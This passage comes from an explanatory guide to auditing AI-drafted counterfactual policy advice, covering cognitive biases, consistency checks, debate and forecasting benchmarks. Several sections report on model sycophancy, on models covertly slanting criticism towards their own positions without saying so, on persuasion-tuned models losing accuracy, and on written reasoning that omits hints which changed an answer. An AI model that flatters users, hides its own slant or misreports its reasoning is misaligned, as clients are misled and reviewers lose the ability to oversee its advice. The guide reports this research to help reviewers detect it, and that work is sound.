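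An author can make the same event seem settled or precarious by choosing which outcome to ask about. To check for this, the reviewer can restate the claim both ways. If the ministry's report gives a 60 per cent chance of blackouts without the reserve, it also implies a 40 per cent chance that there would have been no blackouts that winter. A reader who finds one of these statements alarming and the other reassuring is responding to the wording.

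In further experiments, published in 2001 in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow had some experts divide the violent endings of the missile crisis into more specific kinds and judge each one. These experts gave the violent endings a higher probability than those who judged them as a single group. The effect was stronger among experts who were comfortable with complexity. These experts were less likely to dismiss an unwelcome scenario, but more likely to overestimate the probability of a detailed one.

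In an invented example, an expert puts the chance of a peaceful ending at 80 per cent and of a violent one at 20. When asked about specific kinds of violence, the same expert gives 12 per cent to fighting mainly in Cuba, 8 to a clash mainly at sea, 6 to a conventional war over Berlin and 4 to a nuclear exchange. These add up to 30, so the total including peace is 110, which is impossible. Thinking about each kind of violence has added 10 points to the chance of violence without any new evidence.

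The higher figure may be the better one, since the expert may have overlooked the Berlin scenario at first. But the probabilities have to total 100 per cent, so at least one of them must come down. A draft that describes five ways a rejected policy could have failed and only one way it could have succeeded makes failure look more likely than the evidence does. The reviewer should ask for equal detail on both sides and for probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

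### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Later they asked the same people to remember their estimates. If people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

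*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book on forecasting, reports that many experts overstated the probabilities they had given to events that later happened. Experts who drew on many ideas did this less than those who relied on one big idea. Collins also writes that almost all the experts assumed their own view of the world was correct when they worked out their odds.

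Hindsight can bias advice by making a success look like the certain result of a good policy, or a failure look like something any competent minister would have foreseen. Levy reports that considering counterfactual scenarios can help people partly overcome this bias by reminding them that events could have gone differently. The unpacking experiment shows that this remedy can be taken too far.

A written prediction is a safer protection. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends that historians write down what they expect unseen documents to show before they open them. One example is Britain's First World War debts to the United States. At least one historian concluded that the issue was settled in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew closer. Documents found since then show that the debts went on causing tension for decades. These documents could count as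 evidence against the historian's conclusion because it implied something about what they would show. An adviser can make a claim about a rejected policy testable in the same way by stating in advance what the cabinet minutes should contain if the claim is true.

### Why a model might slant its advice

Many companies train their models partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Raters can't check an answer about what would have happened without a policy the way they can check a sum. They can judge only whether it seems convincing, and an answer that agrees with them is likely to seem convincing. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 per cent. This advantage is small in a single comparison, but training uses a great many comparisons.

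Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment on seven families of models. When users stated a wrong answer as their opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. In another study the paper cites, people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. A client's satisfaction with a report is therefore poor evidence that the report is balanced.

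An assistant can slant its analysis toward a user's views even if the request doesn't state them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested how models explained ten political topics when given information from their earlier interactions with a user. This context often made models more sycophantic. A department that has used the same assistant for months may therefore get advice shaped by what the assistant has learned about the department.

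A model's agreement with the user can also be hard to see. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms that could easily appear in a policy report. A model may leave out a relevant objection, use "balanced" wording that still signals agreement, or express as much certainty as the user seems to have. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that ordinary measures of helpfulness miss sycophancy because agreeable answers look cooperative. It also warns that a model may overstate its confidence in the position it thinks the user holds.

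A model may also write towards a goal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on conversations between 19 models and almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Some training methods made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and some prompts up to 27 per cent. The training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. That loss of accuracy could be measured because the claims could be checked. But if someone asks a model to win support for a gas reserve, its best argument may be about blackouts that never happened, which nobody can check in the same way.

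### Whose opinion the advice follows

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence for a reviewer in *Advising or Convincing?*. They gave six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy, such as whether a universal basic income should replace means-tested welfare. They made each model choose a side six times per question and treated the majority choice as its position. In new conversations, they then asked each model for help while leaning towards one side or the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported and how strongly.

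The researchers compared the replies in pairs, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own position. Suppose a model scores +3 when the user shares its position and −1 when the user leans towards the opposite one. The average, +1, measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference, 2, measures how far the replies follow the user. A model that always argued for its own position would score 4 and 0 on these measures, and one that always agreed with the user would score 0 and 4.

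On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a neutral reply whether the model would take a strong position if forced to choose.

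Across all the topics, the models' own positions affected their criticism. When the user presented the question as a hypothetical and leaned against the model's side, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when the user agreed with the model. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own. All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked to, so testing only that ability would have missed the slant.

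The researchers also examined the internal activity of the three models for which they had access to it. Ministral followed the user's political views almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could identify the side it had chosen with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent. Pushing Qwen's internal activity away from its own side changed its average score on hypothetical questions from +1.29 to −1.76, which suggests that Qwen's own position helped cause the slant. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one English template for each type of request, ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and have not compared the scores with human judgements.

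### Reasons a model leaves out

A model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

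A draft's technical argument for a baseline might be sound even if the model chose that baseline because of a remark in the request. The reviewer should judge the argument on its merits, but shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model made the choice.

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, factual questions and requests for advice. The misleading "some analysts" prompt and the agents with assigned beliefs about immigration are closer to counterfactual advice. It is reasonable to infer that a model drafting a report for a ministry will sometimes choose the branching point or baseline that the ministry would like, but the rates above don't show how often this happens. Pradhan and colleagues also chose questions with no correct answer. Counterfactual claims can be right or wrong, so a model that criticises a client's claim may have better evidence than the client.

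### Record the slant and its direction

A reader can rarely tell from one text why its author chose a particular baseline. The Roman historian Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome. Levy notes that some scholars read this as veiled criticism of the idea that great men make history, and possibly of the emperor Augustus. Livy could also have written it as a patriot who thought highly of Roman soldiers. A flattering baseline in an AI-written report could come from the client's instructions, the model's training, a lack of other data or carelessness. In the experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, each critical reply could have passed for ordinary criticism, and the researchers could see the slant only by comparing pairs of replies.

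The reviewer therefore doesn't need to accuse anyone. It is enough to record each doubtful choice, a reasonable alternative, which conclusion the choice favours and how much it matters. For the gas report, the record might look like this:

| Choice in the report | Reasonable alternative | Favours the ministry? | Effect on the 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2021 | Start in 2019 and keep the old store open | Yes | Falls to 5 |
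| Assumes no other gas purchases | Compare with the rejected import plan | Yes | Falls to 3 |
| Treats blackouts as certain | Use the operator's 20 per cent chance | Yes | Falls to an average of 2.4 |
| Counts January's near miss but not February's leak | Count both | Yes | None, but weakens the case for doubling the reserve |
| Assumes average winter weather | Use the actual, colder weather | No | Rises to 14 |

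The direction matters because errors that point the same way add up instead of partly cancelling out. Knowing the direction also helps the reviewer judge whether chance could explain the pattern. Suppose a longer report contains ten doubtful choices and nine favour the ministry. If each choice were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the chance of nine or more favouring the ministry would be about 1 per cent (11 in 1,024).

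That calculation is only a rough guide. Choices are often linked, since an author who starts in 2021 will probably also use data from 2021. And if the reserve did work well, most honest choices will make it look good. The reviewer should leave out any choice that the draft justifies with evidence, and should record choices that hurt the ministry as carefully as those that help it. Warnings alone offer little protection. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

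Comparing records from several reports can help an auditor find the source of a slant. If the slant changes direction with the client, the model is probably adapting its argument to its users. If the slant is the same for clients who want opposite things, it more likely comes from the model's own position or the data it relies on, and a more neutral request will not remove it.

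## Question the model again in different ways

A reviewer who still has access to the model can compare pairs of replies, as Pradhan and colleagues did, in a few minutes.

In a hypothetical case, two countries that share a river are negotiating a water treaty, and a model has drafted advice for a third country's foreign ministry. The draft estimates the chance of war within ten years at 20 per cent with the treaty and 50 per cent without it. It recommends paying for a dam that would persuade both sides to sign.

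### Ask again in a fresh session

The reviewer first asks for the same judgement in a new conversation, without the draft or any stored memory of the client. Asking "Are you sure?" in the old conversation is a weaker test because the model's earlier answer is still in the context. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving an earlier answer there had a large effect on the next one.

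The reviewer then asks the same question in different words. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the three versions give 25, 50 and 70 per cent for war without the treaty, the draft's 50 is only one of a wide range of answers, and the ministry should see the range. If they give 45, 50 and 55, the figure is stable, but it may still be wrong, as the repeated questions in He's study showed.

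One version of the question should contain only the facts that matter. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely it was that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a separate session. The probabilities often contradicted one another. In the model they studied most closely, irrelevant details in the prompt could make the contradictions ten times larger.

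### Reverse the client and the countries

Next, the reviewer changes a detail that should not affect the answer. In one fresh session, the reviewer tells the model that the ministry wants to sponsor the treaty, and in another that it wants to walk away. The estimated chance of war without a treaty should be the same in both. If it is 50 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second, the estimate has shifted to suit the client.

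Swapping the countries' names is a similar test. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 hypothetical violations of international law. The researchers swapped the attacker and the victim, left the other facts alone, and compared seven models' answers to 5,600 pairs of prompts. A judge model scored each pair from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment. As a control, the researchers also swapped fictional countries and pairs such as France and Germany. Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

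Rewording the opening sentence without swapping any countries also changed the answers substantially, though less than swapping the countries did. A reviewer should therefore ask the original question at least twice before drawing conclusions from a swap.

The auditor should swap the countries' names but leave the dams where they are, because the upstream country can cut off the water whatever it is called. If the answer still changes, the model is relying on something it has learned about the named countries. That may be relevant, for instance if one of them has broken earlier treaties, but then the draft should cite that history.

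The reviewer can also reverse the question. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asked models which country in a dispute had acted "more justifiably" and then which had acted "less justifiably". A model that names the same country both times is reacting to the wording. For the river, the reviewer can ask one session for the chance of war and another for the chance of no war. Answers of 50 and 65 per cent add up to more than 100, which suggests that the model favours whichever outcome the question mentions.

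### Ask for the rival account and the deciding fact

The reviewer should then ask the model, in a fresh session, for the strongest case that the treaty would make no difference. A model can write a rival account of almost anything, so the reviewer reads this one for facts the draft left out. Suppose the account mentions that both armies have stood down twice before without a treaty, because neither government could afford a war. If the records confirm this, the draft must explain why the next crisis would end differently.

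The reviewer also asks which fact would change the answer, but should treat the reply as a guess. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, a model had to rewrite a word problem about jelly beans so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new version was 22, and the model answered 26 when it solved that version. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends testing such guesses in a new session, so that the original answer cannot influence the result.

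*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated in 26 of 30 responses what a short piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help another model predict which edits would matter, so it is better to make the edit and check whether the answer changes.

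If the model's output lists last year's border clash as the deciding fact, the reviewer deletes the clash from the brief and runs the edited brief ten times. If the answers still average 50 per cent, the figure didn't depend on the clash. A remark such as "the minister favours the treaty" is worth testing the same way. The test shows only what the model's answer depends on, and the clash may still matter to the two governments.

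### Change the premise and change it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, then again with a changed premise, then a third time after a second change undoes the first. The first and third answers should match.

In the river example, the reviewer would ask the model for the chance of war if both countries sign, then if the downstream country refuses, and finally if it signs after all. If the first answer is 20 per cent and the third is 35 per cent, the third may still reflect something from the imagined refusal, such as troops at the border. The third question must restore the original case exactly, because a country that refuses and then signs a year later has a different history, for which 35 per cent could be a reasonable answer.

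Lin and colleagues tested six small open models on school maths, competition maths and short computer programs. More accurate models were not always more consistent. On school maths, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised answers. They also used the check as a filter, making a model try again until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This generally improved results on maths problems with altered premises, although Qwen models did worse on one kind when the prompt included worked examples. On altered programs, it improved the Llama models' results and worsened the others'.

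The models wrote all three answers in one response, so they could have copied the first answer into the third. Asking for each answer in a separate session prevents this. Lin and colleagues also point out that a model can get the original question wrong and still pass the check. Their evidence comes from puzzles, so the check's value for policy questions is unknown.

### Check that the probabilities fit together

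The model has already put the chance of war at 20 per cent with the treaty and 50 per cent without it. Suppose that in another session it puts the chance that both countries sign at 70 per cent. Its overall forecast of war must then be 29 per cent:

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29

If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of a treaty, a 20 per cent chance of war with one and a 50 per cent chance of war without one, then out of 100 possible futures, 14 have a treaty and end in war, and 15 have no treaty and end in war. The overall chance of war should therefore be 29 per cent. If a fresh session puts it at 40 per cent, at least one of the four estimates is wrong, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

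In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules of this kind. They took questions about real events, generated logically related ones, and put each separately to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o. They counted a mismatch as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, broke the rule behind the 29 per cent in 45 to 47 per cent of cases.

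The researchers also compared consistency with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The rule most closely related to accuracy was a simpler one, which in this example requires the probability of a treaty followed by war to be 0.70 × 0.20, or 14 per cent. Violations of that rule had a correlation of up to 0.92 with the Brier score. For the 29 per cent rule, the correlation was 0.77 on one of four measures and between −0.11 and 0.20 on the others. A forecaster can pass the 29 per cent rule by answering 50 per cent to every question. Adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

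Some newer models are much more consistent. Potash gave seven of them invented records, such as inspection logs, from which the right answers could be calculated. The overall probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were on average within 2 percentage points of what their other answers implied. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse, and part of their inconsistency remained under every rewording, so averaging several answers would not remove it. In all seven models, larger gaps between the stated and implied probabilities went with larger errors. A large gap is therefore a good reason to investigate a number, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the number is right.

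### Why the rule fails for interventions

The ministry wants to know what its money would achieve, which is a question about an intervention, but the draft's figures describe how often war follows when the two governments sign or don't sign of their own accord. As with the hiring subsidy, a confounder can make the two answers differ. Suppose that relations between the governments affect both the treaty and the risk of war:

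| | Treaty | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Good relations (60 futures) | 50, of which 5 end in war | 10, of which 1 ends in war |
| Hostile relations (40 futures) | 20, of which 9 end in war | 20, of which 14 end in war |

The draft's figures are all correct. War follows in 14 of the 70 futures with a treaty (20 per cent) and 15 of the 30 without one (50 per cent). But governments on good terms are more likely to sign, and less likely to fight whether or not they do. If outside money secured the treaty in all 100 futures, war would follow in 6 of the 60 friendly ones (10 per cent) and 18 of the 40 hostile ones (45 per cent), or 24 in total. If something blocked the treaty in all 100, war would follow in the same 6 friendly futures but in 28 hostile ones (70 per cent), or 34 in total. The treaty therefore lowers the risk of war by 10 percentage points, not the 30 that the draft implies.

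The figures for the two interventions don't satisfy the earlier rule, because 0.70 × 0.24 + 0.30 × 0.34 is 0.27, not 0.29. Hostile governments make up two-thirds of the futures without a treaty but only 40 per cent of all futures, and an intervention applies to all futures. A reviewer who used 29 per cent as the test would therefore reject two correct answers and approve a threefold exaggeration.

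For an intervention, the reviewer should instead check the average across the groups, which for the treaty is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.24. Potash tested this with battery records. Of the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, 59.8 per cent kept most of their capacity. If the technicians had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been lower, at 52.6 per cent, because they had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer and better production line. The models nearly always answered such questions correctly, though DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the observed rate once. But the records named the only confounder and included counts for it, so for the river, the reviewer should ask what could drive both the treaty and war before asking for any numbers.

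### Four altered pasts

A reviewer can also use linked probabilities to test whether a supposed turning point mattered, as Scoblic and colleagues did in a pilot on US-China relations. The pilot covered four schools of American opinion, which differed on how aggressive China's intentions are and how strong its capabilities are. The researchers summarised each school in an 800-word essay, cut that to 80 words, and turned its beliefs into numbers. For example, they estimated that one worried school was 80 per cent confident that China is "more aggressive", and a less worried one 30 per cent.

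A Bayesian network, in which changing one probability updates those that depend on it, linked these beliefs to five possible futures. This gave 20 forecasts, one for each future in each of the four altered pasts. In those pasts, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences, took a harder line with China over the disputed Scarborough Shoal, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

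These changes produced 80 new forecasts, most of them close to the originals. Stronger Taiwanese preparation lowered the most worried school's forecast of Chinese military action only from 39 to 32 per cent. Removing both wars lowered the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan by just 3 points.

A simplified version with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a school thinks an attack is 46 per cent likely if China is aggressive and 11 per cent likely if it isn't. If the school is 80 per cent confident that China is aggressive, its forecast is 0.80 × 0.46 + 0.20 × 0.11, or 39 per cent. If an altered past cut that confidence to 60 per cent, the forecast would still be 32 per cent.

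Scoblic and colleagues give five possible interpretations of their results. The method may be worthless, because numbers and neat categories can't represent overlapping opinions. They may have chosen the wrong numbers, since they estimated the experts' beliefs from what the experts had said and written. They may have tested the wrong events and missed more important ones, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The experts may reject the results because their beliefs are inconsistent. Or the results may be largely right, and these events mattered less than people think.

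The researchers answer the third objection by saying that experts were already arguing about the events tested in the pilot. This justifies the pilot as a study of that argument, but doesn't show which events changed history. The second objection is more serious, although the researchers could address it by working more closely with the experts.

The pilot also updates each school's beliefs as if the school had learned that history went differently. Learning that Taiwan had armed itself heavily might suggest that China had been more threatening, just as a signed treaty suggests good relations. To find out what American pressure would have achieved, the researchers would need to estimate the effect of an intervention.

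When a draft calls an event a turning point, a reviewer can ask the model for today's forecast with and without that event, in separate sessions. If the two forecasts differ by only 7 points, the model's own numbers don't support calling the event a turning point.

### Bring in a critic

Finally, a second model or a person argues against the draft. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and claims about little-known science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not rise among people who questioned a single model defending one side.

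Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In another test, panels of AI judges became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. The reviewer should therefore read the arguments rather than rely only on another model's verdict.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems, and both conditions held in the three pairs where debate improved the judge's verdicts. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. The best format may also depend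 on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did better when the models worked through their disagreements together, while stronger judges did better with a debate.

In the test closest to policy advice, Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had three models answer 202 real forecasting questions, read one another's forecasts and revise their own. The models' error fell by about 4 per cent when they came from different companies, but did not fall when all three were copies of the same model. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a mathematical result that, under certain assumptions, debate between agents with identical information doesn't improve their expected accuracy.

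All these experiments used questions with known answers, so they can't show that criticism improves judgements about events that never happened. Still, one critique takes little time. The reviewer should use a model from a different company, give it sources that the draft didn't use, and ask for faults that someone can check, such as "the treaty has no inspection clause", rather than vague ones such as "the draft is overconfident". The reviewer should check each fault before accepting it.

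### Errors that models share

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent.

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. In one comparison, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. Both would accept 0.5 per cent of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5 per cent if their errors overlapped completely. Pairing models from different families made their errors less alike but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

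Consistency checks expose only some of these errors. They catch a model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", but if two models accept only the second claim, their answers are all consistent and the checks miss the error.

Polling more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

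All the tests in this section could have missed the mistaken belief about Kennedy's resolve. Models trained only on what officials and scholars wrote before the Gorbachev era would probably have given the same explanation however the question was worded, and a critic relying on the same sources would have found little to object to.

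## Score the adviser where the answer can be known

Reviewers can detect an error that everyone shares only by comparing answers with the truth, and nobody can look up what would have happened. But they can ask the adviser similar questions with known answers and count how often it gets them right. A good record doesn't prove the claim under review, but reviewers can use it to decide how much to trust the claim initially.

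### Rerunning history in a simulation

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, built its FOCUS programme on this idea. The programme's announcement, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that little research had measured which approaches to counterfactual forecasting give accurate answers. IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, because researchers can rerun a simulation with one fact changed.

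Quartz described the first round in 2020. In one question, the computer had played the strategy game Civilization V against itself, and the Inca had become the strongest power by turn 500. The forecasters had to judge whether this would still have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. They had a 57-page report on the game and could run 50 games of their own. The researchers reran the simulation many times to measure how much the river mattered.

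Thirty superforecasters, who had scored in the top 2 per cent in earlier tournaments on world events, answered 100 such questions across four simulations. Their team scored 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. Members of the public who followed a structured procedure, alternating solo and group work, scored 0.37 standard deviations above the control group. A third team did about as well as the control group. One superforecaster, the economist Ezra Karger, counted how often each outcome had occurred in the 50 practice games before reading about the Inca.

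Few other results are public. IARPA's summary credits the programme with improving analysts' reasoning but gives no figures. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a conference poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, reports on teams of three who spent 12 hours on 18 questions. Averaging in each member's earlier forecasts improved the team score by 0.0066, while giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about factual outcomes worsened it by 0.0019. Both differences are tiny and the poster gives no margins of error, but the results don't support the assumption that people who are more accurate about factual outcomes are also more accurate about counterfactuals.

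### Saved games with one change

Karger later helped apply the design to language models. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger used Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. They paused eleven games at turn 60 and gave each model a written report on the state of play. Before resuming the games, they asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether one civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

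Across nine models, the average Brier score ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25, so the best model did only slightly better than that and the worst did clearly worse. The average for the nine worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270. All nine answered questions about the report itself almost perfectly, which suggests that they understood the situation but failed to predict how it would develop.

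To test interventions, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and ran the changed copy. They either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They measured the "intervention gain", which is how much closer a model's forecast comes to the result of the changed game when the model is told about the change. Suppose the question is whether a civilisation will hold more than 600 gold at turn 90. A model gives a probability of 30 per cent from the ordinary report and 90 per cent when told about the extra gold. If the treasury does pass 600 in the changed game, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.01, a gain of 0.48.

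All nine models had positive average gains, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are weaker evidence than they look because they don't measure whether the model knew the effect of the change, which is the difference between the two games. When the change is 500 gold and the question is about gold, a model may be able to gain by simple addition. An overconfident model could also gain just by moving its answers towards 50 per cent.

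A placebo control addressed part of this problem. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, a conditional sentence that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 without the sentence, so the wording alone had almost no effect. With the real switch to a republic, its error more than doubled, to 0.360, so the model was responding to the content of the change, but badly. Lee and colleagues call the intervention tests demonstrations, and the tests can't be more than that. The researchers also warn that the game is simplified, with fixed rules and opponents that follow a program. A real government studies its rival's last move and adapts, so skill at predicting these opponents may not carry over to diplomacy.

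Scoring against one continuation of a game also mixes skill with luck. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent to an event with a true chance of 70 per cent will still look wrong three times in ten. So in the November version of the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) reran most saved worlds 1,000 times and scored forecasts against the share of reruns in which the event happened. They tested 24 models in three simulators, mostly at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the models might do better at higher settings.

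The researchers told the models that a share of the 5,000 inhabitants of a disease simulator would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a textbook epidemic formula that used the same report as the models.

The Freeciv results matter more for policy advice. The researchers told each model one true fact about the game's future and asked the question again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that the new forecasts were no better than the old ones when averaged over all the questions. If the same holds for policy, an adviser's claim that a measure would have raised unemployment deserves more trust than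 its estimate of how much.

Every model also overestimated the chances of rare events in a city simulator, giving an average of 5 to 30 per cent to events whose true chance averaged 1.5 per cent. Some overestimation was unavoidable, because the researchers selected events they knew to be rare and the models didn't know this. An adviser that overestimated the chances of disasters in the same way would give policies too much credit for preventing them.

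### Forecasting the past

In pastcasting, a model forecasts a real event that has already happened, using only information available beforehand. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes Bench to the Future 2, which uses 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by December. The researchers saved about 10,100 web pages for each question, so every model searched the same pages. Of the four agents they compared, the one running on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.131, and the others scored between 0.143 and 0.165.

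Human experts then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's weakest forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. In one, the agent gave a 30 per cent chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on the circular economy by the end of the year, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it. The agent overlooked why the government might want the bill now. Brazil was about to host the UN climate summit, and the house passed the bill twelve days before the summit opened. An adviser that misses motives like this will also misjudge how a government would have reacted in an altered history.

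The score is worthless if the model already knows the outcome. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use knowledge of later events to answer the October questions. *OracleProto* (2026) points out that a model's effective cutoff date can vary between topics, so the company's stated date is no guarantee. *WorldReasoner* (2026) found that knowledge from training can substantially inflate the scores of models with recent cutoffs, and therefore dropped every question that opened before a model's cutoff.

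Searches can leak the answer too, since a page with an old date may contain later edits. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) includes instructions for detecting leaks, which also count facts that were secret at the time and came out afterwards. By that rule, a test on the Cuban missile crisis would have to exclude the Soviet evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era.

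A frozen copy of the web prevents leaks through search but not through training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that researchers still need to check whether results on frozen pages match live performance. FutureSearch, the company behind Bench to the Future, says they do, at least for rankings. According to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the benchmark's third edition has 1,907 questions and scores a new system within hours, for about $2,000. FutureSearch sells forecasts, but it also enters live tournaments that other organisations score.

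### Where AI forecasters now stand

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-term questions about world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of leading bots trailed a team of professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to distinguish from chance, although nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

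The human forecasts in the July comparison are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters made them in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

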